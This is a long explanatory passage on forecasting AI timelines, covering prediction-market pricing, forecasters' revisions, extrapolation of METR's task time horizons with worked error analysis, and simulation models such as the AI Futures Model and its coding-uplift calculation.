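| July 31 | 8 cents | 8% |
| August 31 | 27 cents | 19% |
| September 30 | 55 cents | 28% |
| October 31 | 71 cents | 16% |
| December 31 | 86 cents | 15% |

The remaining 14% is the chance of a release after December or never. September is the most likely month, at 28%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after 23 of those 28 percentage points, so the median date is about September 25. The monthly chances are less reliable than the prices because each is the difference between two prices. If every price could be wrong by 3 cents, October's 16% could be anything from 10% to 22%.

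Traders keep prices consistent across deadlines because they can make a risk-free profit when prices are inconsistent. Suppose the October contract fell to 50 cents while September stayed at 55. A trader could buy October for 50 cents and bet against September for 45. At least one bet pays a dollar whenever the model comes out, and both pay if it comes out in October, so the trader makes at least 5 cents.

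These contracts have an advantage over a question about AGI for dating deployment. Traders bet on the release itself, so anyone who forgets safety testing or a shortage of computing capacity loses money. But the contract has to define "release." Only a few partners could use Mythos Preview in April 2026, so whether a contract on "Mythos by April 30" should have paid out depended on whether their access counted.

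Traders can beat some market prices. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and that a developer at its rival Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, but among so many traders, some will do extremely well by luck. FutureSearch's gain is less likely to reflect this kind of luck, but it is small and covers one summer. Neither result is specific to contracts on model releases.

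### Prices on events years away

In January 2026 Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9%, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*. The article is a weak source, since it gives the AI Impacts survey's 2047 forecast as 2040. Even if both prices are right, they can't be combined into one forecast by date, because the Kalshi contract is about OpenAI alone and the Polymarket contract is not.

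Another problem with the 40% figure is that a bet on 2030 ties up money for four years. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, 40 cents would grow to 47 cents by 2030, so buying the contract makes sense only for people who think the chance is above 47%. Betting against it costs 60 cents, which would grow to 70, so that makes sense only for people who think the chance is below 30%. Anyone in between does better by staying out, so a price of 40 cents is compatible with any belief from 30% to 47%.

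Prices are more distorted for unlikely events. A trader who is certain that a 5-cent contract will expire worthless can bet against it for 95 cents and collect a dollar in four years, a return of 1.3% a year. Few people will make that bet, so the price stays too high. An exchange can reduce the distortion by paying interest on money held in open bets.

Long-range markets also tend to have few traders, so one determined trader can move the price a long way. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question had 23 traders and an expected date of 2036. That date may differ from the Metaculus one partly because it is a mean and the Metaculus date is a median. *Metaculus and medians* judged a headline median of 248,000 monkeypox infections in 2022 to be at least four times too low.

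Disputes over wording are the most serious problem for these forecasts. A market price reflects the chance that the judges will resolve the question as yes, which can differ from the chance that the event will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that markets and Metaculus cover too few questions and that people constantly game the resolution criteria. Metaculus marks a question "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and "annulled" when events overturn one of its assumptions, and it scores nobody in either case. Forecasters therefore have no reason to account for these outcomes, and their dates are conditional on the question resolving normally. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that whatever resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI. Seven people betting play money are very weak evidence,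 but their doubt is reasonable.

### Revisions as evidence

A calibrated forecaster has already allowed for the news they expect. Their probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance:

P(event) = Σ P(news i) × P(event, given news i)

Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, but fully expects to be saying 60% next year, should say 60% now.

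FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who have published at least two dates for the automation of most purely cognitive work. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters define the milestone differently and the chart rounds their forecasts to four dates.

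Good forecasters can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, because only the average revision has to be zero. FutureSearch's conclusion that they shouldn't be able to is therefore slightly too strong. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. There is a 90% chance of a quiet year, which would lower the figure to 5%, and a 10% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise it to 55%. The average is still 10%, but the forecaster can be 90% sure that the next revision will be downward. Something like this happened in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster moved their AGI timeline later because unusually fast progress, which had seemed quite plausible, had not appeared.

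The test also works badly on median dates, which naturally drift later in quiet periods. The test would be much easier to apply if forecasters published the probability of arrival by one fixed year and kept updating it.

FutureSearch's record looks more like the result of shared news than of shared bias. The forecasters follow the same model releases and read one another's work, so their agreement in early 2026 is much weaker evidence than a dozen independent judgements would be. Anyone who expected the earlier trend to continue in 2025 would have been wrong.

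Simple arithmetic limits how often a calibrated crowd would revise its forecast as much as Metaculus's did. Suppose that in 2020 the crowd's distribution was lognormal, with a median wait of 50 years and a log standard deviation of 1. It then gave AGI by 2033 about a 9% chance, and in February 2026 it gave 50%. Events that a calibrated crowd puts at 50% happen half the time, so if more than 18% of its 9% forecasts later rose to 50%, more than 9% of those events would happen, contradicting the original forecasts. A calibrated crowd would therefore make a move this large at most 18% of the time. If the 2020 distribution was narrower, with a log standard deviation of 0.7, the limit is about 5%.

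That is reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it. Bias from slow learning should produce many small moves in one direction, but most of this change came in a single year, the year of ChatGPT's release. A single surprise fits the record better, though the crowd of 2020 may also have been far too sure that AGI was distant. Sarma and colleagues argue that earlier dates gain extra support because surveys, crowds and models have all moved the same way. But the AI Impacts date also became much earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the methods' results probably shifted in response to the same event.

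The revisions of late 2026 are harder to excuse. The AI Futures Project, which had said it would update in both directions, moved its dates later in December 2025, earlier in the first quarter of 2026, and slightly earlier again in August. On November 5 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

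The Project called the acceleration very unexpected, and Kokotajlo had given it about a 4% chance. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagrees that it was a surprise, arguing that AI companies had already described fast internal progress and that forecasters should have made many of these changes months earlier. Three changes in the same direction, with the largest coming last, do look like a slow reaction. Todd's October 2026 review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also suggests this, since it found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months.

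Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence behind the latest revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Thezvi thinks the change of direction was right but worries that some forecasters have overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

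## Extrapolating measured trends

A measured trend led the forecasters to change their dates in November 2026, and forecasters can also turn a trend into a date directly. They measure some ability in one AI system after another, fit a line to the results, and work out when the line reaches the level they care about. This method appeals to people who worry about overlooking a step, because they don't have to list the steps, and the slope already includes whatever delays slowed past progress. But the date applies only to the ability they measured. If that ability is success on tidy programming tests, the date leaves out everything that has to happen between passing the tests and using the system for real work.

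### Measuring a time horizon

The trend that forecasters cite most comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed judging an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's task set, adopted in early 2026, has 228 tasks, from questions that take seconds to projects that take about 30 hours, and a computer can mark every result as pass or fail. An AI agent attempts each task six to eight times.

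AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic, to each model's results:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 versions of one problem don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The length of task that a model completes with any other probability p is

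h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a shallow curve with a β of about 0.6. The model fails one in five tasks that take a person a little over an hour, yet the curve implies a 17% chance of success on a task that takes a month. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so the 17% is purely an extrapolation.

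METR gets its intervals from a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon would vary if METR had happened to collect other tasks of the same kind. The intervals are wide:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
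| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last interval comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). At the time, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, and Joel Becker of METR thought that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 hours or 20.

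Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the data put no upper limit on its horizon. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer willing to take several weeks off to do it. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more.

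METR published a larger set of tasks on November 20 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes much longer tasks and some whose results need human judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential, but when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of the evaluations useful. However, METR rated designs by the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

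METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but agents usually finish several times faster than people. On tasks of roughly its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows the code. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't do a day of an experienced employee's work, and success on real work at AI companies is lower than on METR's tasks.

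### From a trend to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. This example starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, with a target of 167 working hours (a one-month task) and a doubling time of four months. Reaching the target takes 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months, which gives May 2027. The table changes one or two of these inputs at a time.

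| Current | Target | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 167 hours | 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 66 hours (top of interval) | 167 hours | 4 months | 5 months | July 2026 |
| 5 hours (bottom of interval) | 167 hours | 4 months | 20 months | October 2027 |
| 12 hours | 167 hours | 7 months | 27 months | April 2028 |
| 12 hours | 2,000 hours | 4 months | 30 months | July 2028 |
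| 12 hours | 2,000 hours | 7 months | 52 months | May 2030 |
| 70 minutes (80% horizon) | 167 hours | 4 months | 29 months | June 2028 |

Measurement error alone spreads the forecast date over 15 months, and the spread is the same for distant targets. Misjudging the current horizon by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, whether the target is a month of work or a century. But if the doubling time is twice the estimate, the wait is twice as long. Better measurement of the latest model is therefore useful for forecasting nearby targets, but the doubling time matters far more as targets get more distant.

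The choice of target affects the forecast as much as either error. Nobody has shown that a model becomes transformative at 167 hours or at 2,000, and using the second figure, about a year of work, adds 15 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50%, as in the last row of the table, nearly doubles the wait, assuming the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at very similar rates, as METR has observed. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about that row than the first, although most discussion of the trend uses the 50% figures.

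The 2025 paper projected that AI would reach one-month tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, as reported in Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). It started from Claude Sonnet 3.7's horizon of 59 minutes and used a doubling time of seven months, which gives a central date of mid-2029. In February 2026, the same doubling time starting from Opus 4.6 gave April 2028, earlier than the original range. The AI Futures Project uses similar arithmetic in one of its estimates for the Automated Coder.

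### Modelling choices and the starting point

METR published a note in March 2026 on how much the 12-hour figure depends on its method of calculation, after finding a mistake in its fitting procedure. The mistake, an unnecessary penalty on steep slopes, had made every curve too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Most of the other reasonable changes the note considers would also lower recent 50% horizons. The last column of this table converts each effect into a shift in the May 2027 date, assuming four months per doubling.

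| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Shape of the curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.5 months later |
| Noise in the task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | 2 months later, possibly 0 to 5 |
| Leaving out tasks with published solutions | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | 3 months later for Opus 4.6 |

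The mix of tasks is the largest source of error and the only one of the four that METR's intervals already include.

The shape of the fitted curve affects the estimated horizons. A logistic curve gives a strong model an almost certain chance of passing very easy tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. To accommodate those failures, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record was strictly better. METR also tried about ten alternative curves, and a logistic with a single slope shared by all the models best predicted results on tasks held out of the fit.

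Noise in the task lengths creates a different bias. METR found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so a model that solves them appears to have solved longer tasks than it did. To estimate this bias, METR added extra noise, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7.6 hours, or 5.3 hours if METR also left out the tasks with published solutions. Starting from 5.3 hours, the trend reaches one-month tasks about 20 months after February 2026 instead of 15.

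The lower estimate is not necessarily better. Five machine-learning tasks with published solutions account for almost all of the 40% drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and the model is good at that type of problem generally. METR put little weight on the noise correction because adding an equivalent amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon.

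An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found an error that instead makes the forecast date too late. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which understates the difficulty of tasks that many people failed. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47% and makes the date one and a half to two months earlier. These corrections probably don't cancel out exactly, but they don't all make the date later.

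### The doubling time

The estimated growth rate of the time horizon has held up better than the estimated horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler varied how the human times entered the calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which might matter. If it did, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, and therefore how fast the horizon is growing.

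Changing the tasks affects the estimated doubling time more than changing the treatment of human times. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days.

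The same chart supports doubling times from about three to about seven months, depending on where the trend line starts. AI systems would reach one-month tasks 11 months after February 2026 if task length doubles every 89 days, or 16 months after if it doubles every 131 days.

The period since 2023 is also an imperfect test of the pace, because the time a task takes humans may be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can handle 3-minute tasks can therefore reach 30 minutes much more easily than it can go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes,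 so the models that followed it crossed this range, and some of their apparent speed probably came from the way difficulty was measured.

But the fast pace continued after the models had left the flat stretch. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and nine months later Opus 4.5 had one of 5.3 hours, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but they support using a doubling time of four months rather than seven in any forecast that starts in 2026.

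### Trends as random walks

The interval around a doubling time describes how well a straight line fits the past. It doesn't account for future shocks, which accumulate and move the trend off that line. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the resulting forecast errors should be. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's unit cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. Each shock carries over into later years, so the series has no tendency to return to its old line.

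A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes takes their average as an estimate of μ and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error of the forecast is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, one for each year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the projection. More data shrinks only the τ²/m term. When the forecast covers as many years as the record (τ = m), the two terms are equal, so half the expected squared error comes from the drift estimate. Forecasters also have to estimate σ from the same few changes. This multiplies the expected square of the error, measured in units of the estimated σ, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With five yearly changes, that factor is 2.

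Farmer and Lafond tested a simple formula for the size of forecast errors on the past costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels and computer hardware. They repeatedly forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from only a few years of data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. When they divided each error by the size the formula predicted, the errors for very different technologies and forecast lengths fell close to a single distribution. The fit improved when they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. A carry-over of 0.63 matched the observed errors, and it makes long-range errors about 40% larger than the simple formula predicts.

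This is good evidence that past trends can give accurate error bars, but the costs of those technologies were easy to define and most of the records covered at least ten years. Time horizons have been growing fast for only about three years, and METR introduced the measure in 2025. To illustrate the formula, suppose that the horizon doubles three times in an average year and that a typical yearly shock is one doubling, which is an invented figure. With three years of data, the typical error is 1.2 doublings one year ahead, 2.4 doublings three years ahead and 4.2 doublings six years ahead. At four months per doubling, those errors equal about 5, 10 and 17 months.

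The formula gives the error in the level at a chosen date, whereas a forecaster of AI usually wants the date at which the level reaches a target. If the logarithm moves continuously as a random walk with a known positive drift, the time at which it first crosses a target follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. For a target a distance a away, the chance of crossing at around time t is proportional to

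t^(−3/2) × e^(−(a − μt)² / (2σ²t))

with a mean of a/μ and a variance of aσ²/μ³. The mean is exactly the answer that the simple doubling formula gives. Like other waiting times, this one leans to the right, so its median and mode are earlier than the simple answer.

With the same drift and shock, the 3.8 doublings to a one-month task take 15.2 months on average, with a median of 14.6, a mode of 13.3 and an 80% interval of 10 to 21 months. Allowing for the uncertainty in a drift estimated from only three years of data raises the standard deviation of the wait from about 4.5 months to 5.4. These figures don't include the error in the starting value or the time a company takes to finish and release a model. Because of that delay, a model will reach one-month tasks inside the company somewhat before a chart of public models can show it.

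### Changes of pace

A random walk allows for shocks, but its drift never changes. The AI data have shown two changes of drift so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for one by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

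Whether such a change lasts depends on its cause. An early 2026 forum essay, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that this one would not last. Companies had gained a lot from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while using only a small share of their computing power for it. They could multiply that share several times at little extra cost. Once reinforcement learning took up a large part of the total, expanding it further would cost as much as any other scaling, and the essay predicted that by 2027 the horizon would go back to doubling every seven months.

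The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence from Anthropic during 2026 pointed the other way. METR worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29 for its November report. The report's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the passages quoted by thezvi, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement had a wider range, 1.3 to 3.

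Much of the extra speed shows up only in models that Anthropic had not released, so a chart of only public models would have missed part of the change. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October 2026.

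METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers this share very uncertain (Infobae, 2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a much larger effect on their own work, a speed-up of about 12 times. METR gave those answers very little weight because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is not the company's. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it’s hard to say exactly how much" (Mother Jones).

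In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in budgets and other inputs, though they do not settle how much AI contributed. Naam adds that Anthropic was behind its rivals for part of the period, so some of its speed came from catching up.

The economists' finding and METR's conflict less than they seem to. METR ruled out training compute, but companies also pay for experiments, staff, data and running AI agents, and spending on agents is a use of AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That increase can be counted as growth in inputs, but METR might count it as acceleration due to AI. The difference matters for a forecast because a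 speed-up that depends on rising budgets ends when budgets stop rising, while one that comes from better AI could produce still better AI and continue. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Part of the apparent change in slope may have been a one-time jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it fitted quite well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope shortens the remaining wait in proportion. At 1.9 times the old pace, a target that was 15 months away is 8 months away, and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives a range of 10 to 5 months. At 1.63 times, the target is a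 little over 9 months away, minus whatever time the jump has already saved.

This arithmetic assumes that growth in time horizons speeds up in step with growth in the index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch AI's index. The index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's measured 131 days. This agreement supports the rule where METR has good data, but nobody has established that it holds for horizons above 16 hours.

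A forecaster must also decide whose pace to extrapolate. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. By the same rule of thumb, OpenAI's horizon doubles every 3.7 months, so 3.8 doublings take about 14 months instead of 8. If the leading company determines the date, the faster figure is the relevant one, but it comes from one company over one year. The indices might also differ even for the same models. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of its range. He would watch Anthropic's most closely, because programming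 matters more for speeding up AI research.

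## Simulation models of AI progress

A trend line extends the past pace of progress, but if better AI speeds up AI research, the pace depends on how advanced AI already is. Forecasters calculate this feedback with simulation models in which AI's abilities affect the research that improves them. These models developed from a simpler method, which estimates how much computation a human-level machine needs and then predicts when someone will have that much.

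### From biological anchors to *AI 2027*

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's estimated processing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used a much more careful version of this method in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. She estimated the computation needed to train a human-level system from several comparisons with biology, such as the capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She also counted better algorithms as extra computation, since halving the calculations a method needs has the same effect as doubling the computer's speed. Forecasters call the product of computation and algorithmic efficiency *effective compute*.

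The date then depends on how much effective compute is needed and how fast effective compute grows. Suppose a human-level system needs ten billion times the effective compute of the largest training run so far. Reaching that level would take 21 years if effective compute triples every year, or 10 years if it grows tenfold every year. Cotra's central estimate was about 2050.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model added a feedback effect that Cotra had left out, in which research speeds up as AI automates more of it. Davidson divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute separates a system that can do 20% of them from one that can do them all. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had also both underestimated how fast compute would grow and algorithms would improve. *AI Futures Model* (2025),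 from the AI Futures Project, reports that Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures. Correcting the inputs therefore moved the date at least as much as adding the feedback did.

The two models published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 were based on benchmarks instead of comparisons with the human brain. They forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", as productive as a company that had 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as skilled as its best one and working 30 times faster. One model extended METR's time-horizon trend to a chosen threshold. The other estimated when AI would max out a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each remaining gap between passing those tests and doing the job. Their median forecasts were 2027 and 2028.

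In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of both models. It challenged the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, an endless series of doublings takes 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 40 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on a fixed date, almost regardless of where it starts. An AI limited to one-second tasks would reach one-year tasks in 36 months, and an AI that could already do one-hour tasks would take 27 months. Titotal argued that neither theory nor data justified such an influential curve, and that the models' estimates of how much AI was already speeding up research did not fit the past.

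The forecasters accepted part of this criticism. Lifland corrected the model, and in July 2025 he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because a METR trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He and Kokotajlo still preferred to assume the accelerating curve.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the same team replaced both models with a single larger one, the AI Futures Model. Each simulated moment goes through the same loop:

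1. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency: E = C × S.
2. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of E grows. The curve levels off slightly above 100%, at 105% by default, so that AI can eventually do every task.
3. The company divides its programmers and AI agents among the coding tasks. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the ones AI can't yet do hold up the rest. Extra workers also get in each other's way, and four times as much coding labour produces only about twice as much.
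4. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Faster coding helps less and less if the company has no spare chips for the experiments.
5. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, multiplies the value of those experiments. The model assumes that a top human researcher has several times the taste of a median one, and that AI's taste improves with effective compute.
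6. The resulting research effort, R, raises software efficiency at the rate dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R. This raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If research effort is growing steadily and then permanently doubles relative to that trend, software efficiency ends up 2^(1/β) times as high as it would have been. With β at 0.65, that is a 2.9-fold gain, or about eight months of progress if efficiency is growing fivefold a year. In the *AI 2027* models, the same doubling would have permanently doubled the growth rate, an assumption the team hadn't noticed it was making.

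The simulation reaches the Automated Coder milestone when AI alone can do the whole range of coding work. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers' taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. After that comes AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work.

The team originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set it, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift.

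### The uplift calculation

The authors give coding uplift the most weight. Their simplified version of the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

With Kokotajlo's August values (2 now, 20 needed, doubling every five months), this is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. The table shows results for other doubling times and for an uplift of 32, the level at which the full model typically places the Automated Coder. All dates count from mid-August 2026.

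| Doubling time | Uplift of 20 | Uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months (November 2027) | 17 months (January 2028) |
| 5 months | 21 months (May 2028) | 25 months (September 2028) |
| 8 months | 34 months (June 2029) | 40 months (December 2029) |

Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays the forecast date by a few months, whereas the choice of doubling time shifts it by more than a year and a half. But the evidence for the doubling time is thin. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, two and a half times the survey figure, in deference to researchers who felt progress was slower.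 The surveys also aren't directly comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

Anthropic's employees may well exaggerate the excess, but if they do so by the same factor in every survey, the doubling time is unaffected. If the exaggeration doubled between the surveys, the true doubling time was 2.7 months instead of two. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

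Halstead worries for a different reason that this trend may not continue. Uplift might grow more slowly if agents' trustworthiness and judgement improve more slowly than their technical skill, because a company can't hand over its coding to an agent, however skilled, if people still have to check its work. Past uplift figures already reflect some of this checking, but it might become the main constraint later.

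### From ranges of inputs to a distribution of dates

A miniature simulation shows how uncertain inputs produce a distribution. Let the present uplift be 1.5, 2 or 4, the required uplift 10, 20 or 32, and the doubling time 3.5, 5 or 8 months, with all values equally likely. That gives 27 combinations. The shortest wait is under 6 months, the longest is 48, and the median is 21. Dropping the three shortest and three longest waits leaves a range of 11 to 34 months, or July 2027 to June 2029. (The uplifts of 1.5 and 10 are invented for this example.)

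Monte Carlo runs of the full model do the same thing with many more inputs, drawn at random from continuous ranges. Some inputs are correlated. For example, the team assumes that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together, which makes very fast and very slow runs more common than they would be with independent draws.

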